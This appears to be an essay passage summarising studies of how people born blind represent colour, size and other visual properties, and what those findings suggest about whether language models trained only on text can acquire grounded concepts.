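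*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) summarises a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But the blind participants didn't use colour when they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups. They knew that bananas are yellow, but that fact played little part in how they thought about bananas. Language models show a similar gap when they rate how strongly words relate to emotion but rarely mention emotions in free association.

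The same paper describes a study by Kim and colleagues of people's knowledge of animals' appearance. Blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. People often mention how big elephants are but rarely compare bears with cows, so blind people may have learned only the first fact from conversation. They could also have inferred some of what they know. Somebody who learns that a crow is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings without hearing a crow described. A correct answer doesn't show whether a person or a language model learned the fact from a description or inferred it.

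Blind people's concepts seem to differ from sighted people's mainly in detail. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups disagreed more about the similarity of animals, such as a crow and a dove, than of places, such as a swamp and a bay, and that they disagreed most about birds. Even so, the brains of people born blind showed robust specialisation for living things. Sighted people in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology, so the disagreement over birds needn't mean that blind people have a poorer concept of them.

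In a 2025 study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed concepts through silent gestures and listed the features of things. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people handle, such as a banana, which both groups might mime peeling. Blind people also listed fewer perceptual features for animals.

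People born blind can talk fluently and mostly correctly about properties they have never perceived, which is good evidence against the view that every concept requires the matching perception. But they also learn what words are about by peeling bananas, stroking dogs and hearing them bark, and talking to people who correct their mistakes, none of which a model trained only on text can do. The evidence from blind speakers shows that language and inference can fill in for one missing sense when a person has a body and the other senses. Nobody is known to have learned a first language from text alone, so no known human case can show whether language could supply everything that the senses and a body provide.
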